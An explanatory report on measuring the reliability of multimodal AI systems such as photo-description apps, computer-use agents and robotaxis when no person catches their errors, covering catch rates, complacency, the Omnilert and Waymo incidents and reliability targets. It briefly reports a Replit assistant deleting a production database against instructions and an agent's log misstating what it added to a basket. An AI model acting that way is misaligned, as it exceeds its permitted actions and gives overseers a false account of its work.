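# Measuring the Reliability of Multimodal AI Systems in Open Conditions Without a Human Fallback

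## What reliability, open conditions and human fallback mean

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of input, such as images, sound, text or sensor readings, and uses them to answer or act. Its reliability is the probability that it does its task without failure over a stated amount of use in stated conditions. Engineers developed ways to measure the reliability of machines long before anyone applied them to AI, and much of their method carries over. Measuring the reliability of these AI systems is difficult because people now use them in kitchens, on streets and on ordinary computer screens, where nobody selects the inputs in advance and often nobody stands ready to correct a mistake.

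A phone app that describes photographs to blind people is a simple multimodal system. The user points the camera at a tin, a letter or a thermostat and asks a question, and a model that handles images and text together produces a spoken answer. A computer-use agent receives a written instruction and a screenshot, responds with a click or some typing, then receives a new screenshot and repeats the process until it treats the task as finished. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software merges the readings into one picture of the road, predicts where everything on it will move, and uses those predictions to steer and brake. Unlike the app, which only answers questions, the agent and the robotaxi take actions that can have irreversible results, such as a collision or, in many cases, a payment.

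Using several inputs helps when one can cover for another, as when radar still measures distance while low sun blinds a camera. But it also adds ways to fail. In *Shift Happens*, a session at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ni and Goyal point to shifts in the mix of inputs, missing kinds of input and uneven data quality. Their premise is that multimodal models do well on curated benchmarks but often fail unpredictably in the real world, though they give no failure rate.

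### Reliability, accuracy, capability and robustness

The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the standard engineering definition: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be in hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the writer names the unit. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams breaks the definition into four parts (a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions) and calls a reliability statement complete only when it has all four, so "Our agent is 95% reliable" is incomplete because it gives only a probability.

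Adams shows with an example why the length of the job matters. Two manufacturers each advertise a product with an average life of 100 hours. Product A fails at a constant rate, so its chance of surviving the first ten hours is e^(−10/100), or 0.905. Product B's lifetimes follow a bell curve around 100 hours with a standard deviation of 40, and its chance of surviving ten hours is 0.988, so B is better for a ten-hour job. For a 150-hour job, the same formulas give about 0.22 for A and 0.11 for B, which makes A the better choice.

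Accuracy, the figure that AI developers most often publish, is also an average, the mean score on a test set. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines accuracy more broadly as closeness to the true values, and recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected use. Capability means only that the system can do the task at least once. Robustness means that performance holds up when circumstances change. An agent that completes an expense form on one try in ten has the capability. If it completes 95 of 100 test forms, its accuracy is 95%, and if it still does so after the website's owner moves the buttons, it is robust to that change. None of these results gives the probability that it will complete next month's forms on the live site without a wrong entry.

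*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and proposes twelve metrics for the purpose. Suppose an office has 100 equally common kinds of errand and a choice of two agents. The predictable agent always fails on the same five kinds, say those that involve picking a date from a pop-up calendar, and never on the rest. The erratic agent has a 5% chance of failing on any errand, so both agents score 95% on accuracy.

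The office can send the calendar errands to a clerk and leave everything else to the predictable agent, which will then not fail at all. It can't do this with the erratic agent, because every errand is equally likely to fail. At 20 errands a day, the erratic agent's chance of a day without failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and someone has to check every result. However, retrying helps only with the erratic agent, because the predictable agent fails calendar errands every time. If someone notices that the erratic agent has failed, a second independent attempt will usually succeed, and both attempts fail on average only once in 400 errands.

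All this assumes that somebody has found the five kinds. Until then, an office that draws its errands at random gets the same 36% from either agent. An employee who only books appointments gets a failure every time, even though the system scores 95%. A blind user who mostly needs help with handwriting could be in the same position with a photo app that reads print almost perfectly.

### Open conditions and the operating domain

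A curated test set holds inputs that somebody has chosen, usually cleaned, and labelled with correct answers. In open conditions, nobody selects, cleans or limits the inputs before the system receives them. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a case from his own work on insects. Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by the small animals that live in it. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and a classifier trained on photographs of them identified about 90% correctly.

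The 90% figure held only for a stream that contained nothing but the classifier's 54 groups. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and trash, but the classifier had to assign everything to one of the 54 groups. In 2011 the researchers estimated an equal error rate of 20% for separating unfamiliar things from those groups. At that setting, the classifier would reject one in five of the insects it was built to identify and accept one in five of the unfamiliar things. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody solved this problem.

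The case is old, and a current model trained on a vast range of images would recognise a leaf. Dietterich credits such models with revolutionary improvements in how they represent images, but adds that their learned knowledge may be unreliable. Broader training leaves fewer things unfamiliar to a model, but it does not eliminate them. His example for cars is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle, which could not have been in the training data of a car built before it was invented.

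A system's operating domain is the set of places, times, users and tasks for which it is declared fit. It is broader than the curated set but narrower than the whole world. Carmakers call it the operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016, includes the example of a vehicle that may operate only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A photo app's domain might be printed English labels at reading distance, excluding dosage instructions.

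Defining a domain narrows the conditions but leaves them open. A dog that nobody has photographed beforehand can still run out inside the fence of that base. The limit also needs something to enforce it. A map can keep a robotaxi inside a district, but a phone app can't control which bottle from the medicine cabinet a user photographs. Unless the app detects that the bottle is outside its domain, the user gets an answer anyway. Declaring the 54 groups as the insect classifier's domain would have achieved nothing unless a person sorted the catch first.

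### Failure, severity and exposure

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so an agent that completes its task by an unauthorised action has failed. They also count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure of reasoning. This criterion is sensible for an engineer looking for weaknesses, but it is hard to apply in the field, where the user of a photo app hears only the answer.

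Outcomes can also mislead. Dietterich describes a car whose rule is to keep two metres from every pedestrian. The car's log shows that it kept this distance, but only because a pedestrian saw it coming and jumped clear. A definition of failure has to state whether such cases count as failures before the counting begins.

Severity is the amount of harm a failure causes. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a harmless formatting error with deleted files, and cite an AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% looks fine in an average. A failure rate therefore means little without the severity of the failures it includes, since a photo app that calls a navy shirt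 black makes one error, as does one that misreads an allergen on a label.

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Ten bad descriptions in 1,000 requests is a failure rate a thousand times higher than ten in a million, though a list of incidents would look the same. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls (each time an agent uses a piece of software) as units for AI systems, and they decline to compute rates from incident reports that lack such a denominator. The choice of unit can also make a system look more reliable than it is in use. If an agent makes one uncorrected error in every 1,000 clicks, and a task needs 50 clicks and any error spoils it, the agent completes 0.999^50 of its tasks, or about 95%. It therefore fails about one task in twenty, and the person who handed over the task cares about that figure more than the error rate per click.

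### Kinds of human fallback

A human fallback is a person who can notice a failure, or receive a request for help, and fix the problem before it causes harm. Each time the person takes over, corrects or advises the system counts as an intervention. Interventions lower the rate of harm but do not make the system's own errors less frequent, so anyone planning to remove the person has to know which kind of fallback is in place.

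| Person | When the person can act | How the failure comes to light | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on the spot | While the system is acting | The supervisor sees it | A safety driver behind the wheel of a test robotaxi |
| Remote assistant | After the system has asked | The system reports that it cannot go on | An employee who looks through a stopped car's cameras |
| Reviewer before release | Before the output takes effect | The reviewer reads the output | A radiologist who signs a draft report |
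| Later auditor | Days or weeks afterwards | The auditor samples the records | An accountant who goes through an agent's payments |
| The user | On receiving the output | The user compares it with other knowledge | A sighted person who glances at the tin |

The auditor fits the definition only where the harm is slow or reversible. An audit can lead to the recovery of a duplicate payment but can't undo a collision. The user is a fallback that developers don't have to provide, but the people who most need a photo app can't check its answers by looking. A blind person who asks what a tin contains may be able to shake it or ask a neighbour, but he often has no reason to doubt a fluent answer.

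J3016 defines remote assistance narrowly, as information or advice for a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving, and it would not have requested help if it had mistaken a solid object for an empty bag.

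J3016 also makes the clearest distinction between systems that rely on a person and systems that do not. At Level 2 of its six levels, the driver watches both the road and the system, and corrects the driving when necessary. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operating domain, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after making that request. At Level 4, the system must handle the emergency itself and reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Passengers need do nothing. For example, a Level 4 taxi that develops a fault in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help.

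(The standard uses "fallback" for the car's response as well as the person's. "Human fallback" means only the person.)

Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing that the car can stop safely without a person. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, explains that a Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself when there is a shoulder. It remains Level 3, and still needs a person, because it cannot do so everywhere, for example on a bridge without shoulders.

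The levels describe the roles a designer has assigned, not how well anyone performs them. Under the standard, a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 covers every error. SAE International compares the Level 3 user to someone who hears a fire alarm without having been watching it. The user is expected to respond to a request to take over or to a burst tyre, but if the system misses a pedestrian and raises no alarm, nobody is assigned to notice. A Level 4 system has the same gap because it makes a safe stop only after detecting that something is wrong.

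Outside vehicles, the closest equivalent to a safe stop is often abstention, in which the system declines to answer or act because it judges an error too likely. Pan and colleagues count a system as having behaved reliably when it abstains or passes the case to a human reviewer. Without a reviewer, abstention is the only one of these options left. The failure rate of a system that can abstain should be reported with its coverage, the share of cases it answers, because a photo app that always declined would have no wrong answers but zero coverage. A computer-use agent is harder to stop safely. For example, if it stops after cancelling an old booking but before making the new one, the user is left without a booking.

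## Work out who catches the errors

When a person has been catching a system's mistakes, a good safety record belongs to the two of them together, and it can't show how the system would do alone. Anyone who plans to remove the person therefore needs to know how many errors the person catches now. One equation connects the figures:

harm rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught in time)

The error rate here is the unaided failure rate, the rate at which the system would fail if nobody stepped in. Suppose an agent that pays invoices gets 2% of them wrong, and a clerk catches 95% of those errors before any money leaves the account. The other 5% get through, so the harm rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is one invoice in 1,000. To match that harm rate without the clerk, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.1%, a 20-fold reduction.

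Before deploying an agent without a clerk to catch its mistakes, the office has to ask whether the agent almost never makes any. An agent can work alongside a clerk for years without coming near that standard, because it only has to make few enough mistakes for one clerk to keep up with.

To keep the harm rate the same without the clerk, the agent's error rate must fall by a factor of 1 divided by the share of errors the clerk misses. That factor is 2 if the clerk catches half the errors, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The better the clerk, the less we can learn about the agent from the harm rate. A harm rate of 0.1% could come from an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time with a clerk who catches half its errors, or from one that is wrong 10% of the time with a clerk who catches 99%.

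Small mistakes in estimating how many errors the clerk catches also matter. If she catches 90% rather than 95%, the harm rate is 0.2%, twice what the office believes. The office should calculate the rate separately for each level of severity, because a clerk who spots every duplicate payment may still miss a payment to a fraudster.

### Noticing the error

Developers rely heavily on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Those figures show how often people are in a position to catch errors, but whether they prevent harm depends on five conditions. They must notice the error, notice it in time to prevent the harm, and have the authority and information to act. There must also be enough people to handle the errors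 that arrive at once, and they must not be making the same mistake as the machine.

Noticing errors is hard, even for people who are trying. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, which the checks did not cover. In a billing task, for example, the code left out refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

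Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases a participant's test produced evidence of the fault, but in five of these the participant looked at the evidence and did not recognise it.

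At a catch share of 39%, the invoice agent's 2% error rate would give a harm rate of 1.2%, and removing the clerk would raise it only to 2%. A fallback that catches so few errors is easy to replace. But the 39% figure should not be applied to other work, because the faults were artificial, the stakes were low, and the share of participants who fixed a fault ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Four tasks in six also contained a fault, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad invoice in fifty.

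That difference matters because of automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a system less closely the more reliable it has seemed. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that it sets in quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

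Complacency makes the clerk's catch rate depend on the agent's error rate. Suppose the invoice agent improves and gets 1% of invoices wrong, but the clerk, with fewer errors to find, relaxes and catches 90% of them instead of 95%. The harm rate is 0.01 × 0.10, still 0.1% despite the better agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that supervising erodes the skills it requires, so the clerk may also be losing the ability to recognise a bad invoice.

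Computer-use agents add another difficulty, because the supervisor often sees the agent's account of its work before seeing the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm run such an agent on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical trouble, person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect recipes from a website, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from annual passes to an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the basket held two.

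The researchers then built a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before. The groups were small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but both studies found high confidence among people who missed errors. A supervisor's confidence that the output looks right is therefore poor evidence of the share of errors they catch.

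The time reviewers spend is somewhat better evidence. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. If a reviewer approves hard and easy cases equally quickly, or if the record of corrections contains only crashes and obvious nonsense, nobody is noticing the plausible errors. A photo app for blind people may have no record of corrections at all, because the user cannot check the answer.

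### Making the same mistake as the machine

A person who looks closely and is free to object can still make the same error as the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

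Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a hospital takes its readers' 80% accuracy as the share of those errors they would catch. It would expect wrong ratings in 0.4% of cases. If inexperienced readers catch only 20% of the machine's errors, the rate is 1.6%, four times as high. The experiment used simulated suggestions with an unusually high error rate, so it measures how far advice can sway a reader, not what happens in any particular clinic. But a hospital that made this assumption would underestimate its errors wherever people see the machine's answer first.

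*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls for measuring how often a person and a machine together detect a problem, and how far their errors coincide, instead of scoring the machine by itself. When their errors coincide, the two often agree on cases that later turn out wrong. This is likely whenever the reviewer works from the same material as the system, as the participant with the pizza order did. Looking at the basket again, instead of the log, would have been an independent check.

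### Time, authority and information

How much time a fallback has to catch an error depends on what the system does next. Magentic-UI, the agent interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, gives the user time by waiting for approval before any irreversible action. A moving car can't wait in the same way. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote assistants at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers four to seven metres while a picture goes out and an answer comes back, even if the assistant needs no time to think. Waymo's assistants therefore give advice only on request, and the car can reject it, so an evaluator can credit them with catching errors only when the car has stopped or slowed to ask. When a fallback has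 too little time, the interventions in the log are dated after the harm, and the corrections consist of refunds and apologies.

A reviewer may also catch an error quickly and still be unable to stop the response to it. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a program that searches school camera video for guns, flagged a student's bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A statement from the county's schools and police, published by the East County Times in *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 school safety officials and a police employee had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police handcuffed and searched the student, who said that an officer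 had pointed a gun at him.

*Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile, CNN) reports that the principal had not realised the reviewers had cancelled the alert. Omnilert also sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators, for information only. So although the reviewers were supposed to decide before anyone acted, other people already had the unreviewed alert. In a log of review decisions, this case would appear as an error caught within two minutes, but in the equation it belongs among the errors that got through.

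Omnilert told CNN that its process had "functioned as intended". The review worked, but the arrangement around it did not. The school system's remedy is to remind staff of the procedure in annual training. A stronger remedy would be to hold each alert until a reviewer has confirmed it, though this would delay the alert by a minute or two when the gun is real.

Wrong or missing information can turn the fallback into a source of errors. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop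 arms were still out, without a crash. The investigators have not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer.

The harm-rate equation leaves out such cases because it assumes that a person can only remove errors. A fuller version adds a term for the errors people introduce. If a system refers 1% of its tasks to a person, and 2% of the person's answers turn a safe pause into a harmful act, the person adds 0.02 percentage points to the harm rate. That would raise the invoice agent's harm rate from 0.1% to 0.12%.

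### Capacity and the San Francisco blackout

An average day is a poor test of whether there are enough people to help, because requests can arrive together. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later.

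Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars added to the congestion by standing at intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

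Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the regulator classes as stops in which a car cannot go on without outside help. More than 96% of these nevertheless ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing them by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although only 829 cars were in the area.

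According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March hearing that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was supposed to be the fallback for stalled cars, but the same event overloaded both it and the assistants.

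Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that several experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo later described a queue rather than a broken connection. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

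Waymo published its staffing figures two months after the blackout. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The number on duty during the blackout may have been different. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their cars, so the request rates below are invented.

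Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 1,500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 25 assistants busy. With 70 on duty, the company seems to have nearly three times the staff it needs. Now suppose an event makes every car send four requests an hour. The cars send 200 requests a minute, but 70 assistants can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute.

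A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly and eventually levels off. With these numbers, it levels off at about 900 stationary cars, almost a third of the fleet, each waiting more than six minutes. If answers take 45 seconds instead of 30 because assistants now face jammed intersections, more than half the fleet ends up waiting. The company would have needed 100 assistants to keep up in the first case and 150 in the second.

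In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered.

Researchers had studied the problem at a much larger scale before the blackout. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. An emergency that stopped cars over a large area could produce 147,000 requests at once. Operators answer requests promptly at both 20% and 80% of capacity, so a coming shortage isn't visible in the daily figures. It appears only during an event that pushes demand past capacity, when waiting times climb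 from seconds to minutes.

A shortage of assistants does less harm if the system can wait safely. Smith argues that if a car waits for help in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not, it has not made the safe stop that Level 4 requires and arguably belongs at Level 3. On that view, the cars at the dark intersections had a human fallback but no adequate safe stop for when the assistants were busy.

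Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in a marked region need not contact an assistant at a dark signal, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), by ABC7 News. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes the person who used to confirm the crossing. The added risk depends on how often an assistant's answer used to stop a car from making a mistake. The change adds little risk if the assistants almost always confirmed what the car had intended, but if they stopped one crossing in fifty, the car now has to get those right without help.

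### A checklist for a claimed fallback

The following checks can be made before anyone decides how far to trust a system that is supposed to have a person behind it.

1. Find out who the person is on each shift and what that person sees. If it is the user, establish whether the user can check the output at all.
2. Plant known errors among live or realistic cases, make them plausible and rare, and count how many the person catches before they would take effect. Until somebody has done this, the catch share is a guess and should earn the system no credit.
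3. Have the person judge a sample of cases before seeing the system's answer, then compare those judgements with the ones made afterwards. A large shift towards the system's wrong answers means that the two share mistakes.
4. Measure the time from the error itself, not from the alert, to the correction. Compare it with the last moment at which anyone could still have prevented the harm.
5. Cancel a test output and follow it to everyone who received the original. Someone who can still act on it has to learn of the cancellation and be bound by it.
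6. Work out how many requests would arrive if one event affected every copy of the system at once, and divide by what the people on duty at that hour can handle. Include the hotline and the retrieval crews.
7. Leave a request unanswered and watch what the system does. If it waits somewhere dangerous, it depends on a prompt reply every time.
8. Count the cases in which the person's answer made things worse, and add them to the harm rate.

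## Set the reliability bar

Without a clerk or a safety driver to catch mistakes, every error the system makes can reach somebody, so someone has to set a reliability bar in advance. This is the failure rate, for a given severity and unit of use, that a system must stay below before anyone deploys it. Setting the bar means deciding how severe each kind of failure is, what unit of use to count in, what to compare the system with, what rate to allow for each severity, and for which users and places those rates must hold. These decisions turn "reliable enough to read medicine labels" into a claim that a test can refute, such as "fewer than one wrong dose in 100,000 readings of printed English labels by blind people at home".

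### Sort failures by severity

Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. Multimodal systems likewise need a separate reliability bar for each class of failure severity, and four classes are enough for most systems.

| Severity | Photo app | Computer-use agent | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance: costs a little time | Asks for a second photograph | Opens the wrong page and goes back | Waits too long at a junction |
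| Recoverable loss: someone can repair it at a cost | Misreads a use-by date, so good food goes in the bin | Pays an invoice twice | Scrapes a parked car |
| Serious harm: nobody can fully undo it | Reads out ten times the correct dose | Deletes the only copy of a contract | Breaks a cyclist's leg |
| Catastrophe: death, or serious harm to many | Misreads decimal points for every user after an update | Publishes a hospital's patient records | Kills a pedestrian |

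Evaluators should classify a failure by what it could plausibly lead to. A wrong dose that the user happens not to take still belongs in the third row. If it were classed as a nuisance because the user was lucky, evaluators would learn of the system's worst errors only after they had hurt someone.

When failures are only a nuisance, time is often a good enough measure. A home robot that saves its owner ten minutes on a good day and causes an hour of cleaning on a bad one breaks even if it fails one day in seven. This calculation doesn't work for serious harm, so the bar has to come from a comparison instead.

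### Four comparisons

The most familiar comparison is with the average person who does the job now. If cars that cause fewer injuries than the average driver replace average drivers, fewer people get hurt, and each year spent waiting for a better car leads to injuries that could have been avoided. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the robotaxi company Cruise and now runs a home-robot company, made this argument on the podcast Cheeky Pint, where he said he expects many people to get hurt because robotaxis are spreading too slowly.

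The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. If 5% of driving is done by people who crash ten times as often as careful drivers, the average rate is 1.45 times the careful rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than average still crashes 16% more often than a careful driver, so it is more dangerous for anyone who would otherwise have travelled with a sober, attentive taxi driver.

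The stricter comparison is with a careful and competent person. The best argument for it is that people already owe each other this much care. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, British law judges human drivers by that standard. But nobody records the crash rate of careful and competent drivers as a group. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority has suggested defining such a driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This definition is unusually concrete about skill, but it still doesn't provide a crash rate.

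The Department for Transport (2026) reports in *Automated vehicles* that Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on both of these standards and on a third, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Respondents agreed on little except that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general.

Many users of photo apps have no sighted person to ask instead. A blind man alone in his kitchen at night can use the app to identify a tin, or he can feel it, guess, or wait until morning. Comparing the app with those alternatives is the best way to avoid withholding something useful because it is imperfect. However, the alternative is sometimes a safe delay. If he would have left an unidentified pill in its box until he could phone a pharmacist, a fluent wrong answer makes him worse off than having no app.

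An absolute limit caps a system's failure rate without comparing it with people's. Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would expect one such failure in about 330 years. The case for an absolute limit is strongest where one fault could affect every copy of a system at once, because no single careless person can do damage on that scale. But an absolute limit can rule out a system that is far better than anything people now have.

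The reliability bar should depend on who bears the risk. When only the user can get hurt, and knows it, it is fair to compare the system with what the user would otherwise have. Passers-by haven't agreed to any risk, so the developer owes them a system that behaves at least as well as a careful and competent person would.

### Better on average, worse for some

Human drivers in a town might injure 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. If an automated fleet replaced those drivers and injured 40 people in cars and 30 on foot each year, total injuries would fall by 30%, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%.

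Someone who wants the fewest total injuries would let the fleet in, because keeping it out means 30 more injuries every year. The objection is that the fleet would make passengers safer but put pedestrians at greater risk, even though pedestrians gain nothing from the ride and can't avoid the cars by refusing to buy one. The two sides disagree about whether fewer injuries to passengers can make up for more injuries to pedestrians, which crash data can't settle.

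The Department for Transport sides with pedestrians, but not consistently. In explaining the draft British principles, it says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. Under the draft principle itself, developers need only avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group, which allows a proportionate increase. An evaluator should choose between these two standards before seeing the results.

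The conflict is often avoidable. The operator could keep the fleet off streets with many pedestrians until it injures no more of them than human drivers do, and still get most of the benefit on other roads. This works only if someone has set a separate bar for pedestrians. A developer can't set a bar for every group, because the smaller the group, the longer it takes to gather enough evidence about it. It should choose groups for which there is a particular reason to expect worse results, such as wheelchair users if the training images contain few wheelchairs.

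The right bar also depends on place. In comments on draft EU rules, the ETSC, a European road-safety council, said the data behind a safety target should be recent and match the area and the service. Its example is automated valet parking, where decades-old national figures for other kinds of vehicle could set the bar so low that parking became more dangerous. *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from France's DGITM, separates some of the French data in this way, giving separate accident rates for buses and coaches in urban public transport outside the Paris region.

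### Nines and compounding

Engineers often state high reliability in nines. One nine is 90% success, two nines are 99%, three are 99.9%, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. People use these terms loosely for values in between, so 95% also counts as one nine.

The calculation for the 50-click agent applies to any task that fails if a single step fails. If a task has n independent steps, each with success rate p, the chance of completing it is p^n.

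| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent attempt a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. An agent that must finish 99% of its 100-step tasks needs four nines (99.99%) on every step.

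Actual task reliability can be higher than the table shows. An agent may notice and undo its own mistakes, and if it repairs nine in ten of them, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%. Errors also tend to cluster, and an agent that makes all its mistakes on one confusing website fails fewer tasks than one that spreads the same number evenly. The evaluator can therefore use the formula to turn a bar for the task into a first target for each step, but should still measure whole tasks.

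The unit matters here too. Five nines per mile means one failure in 100,000 miles, while five nines per five-mile trip means one in 500,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour, five nines per second means one failure every 28 hours of driving, or about 830 miles.

The best-known comparison of this kind for robots comes from Vogt and has changed in the retelling. *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an analyst's note by Asplund, reports Vogt's view as being that home robots need only one nine, against five or six for self-driving, because a failure leaves a toy on the floor instead of killing someone. Vogt's own account on Cheeky Pint was narrower. His team emptied a basket of 49 toys onto a floor and told an early prototype to tidy up, and in half an hour it put away all but one. He called this "like 95%, one 9 of reliability" (48 out of 49 is 98%) and recalled that the people watching wanted to buy the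 robot immediately. He then said self-driving needs five or six nines to succeed commercially, but didn't give a unit.

Vogt reported that one nine impressed an audience in a single run at a task where failure does no damage. A missed toy leaves the room as it would have been without the robot, so the buyer forgives it. He didn't propose one nine for home robots in general. In the same conversation, he said his company would not start with dishes or laundry because mistakes there have very serious consequences.

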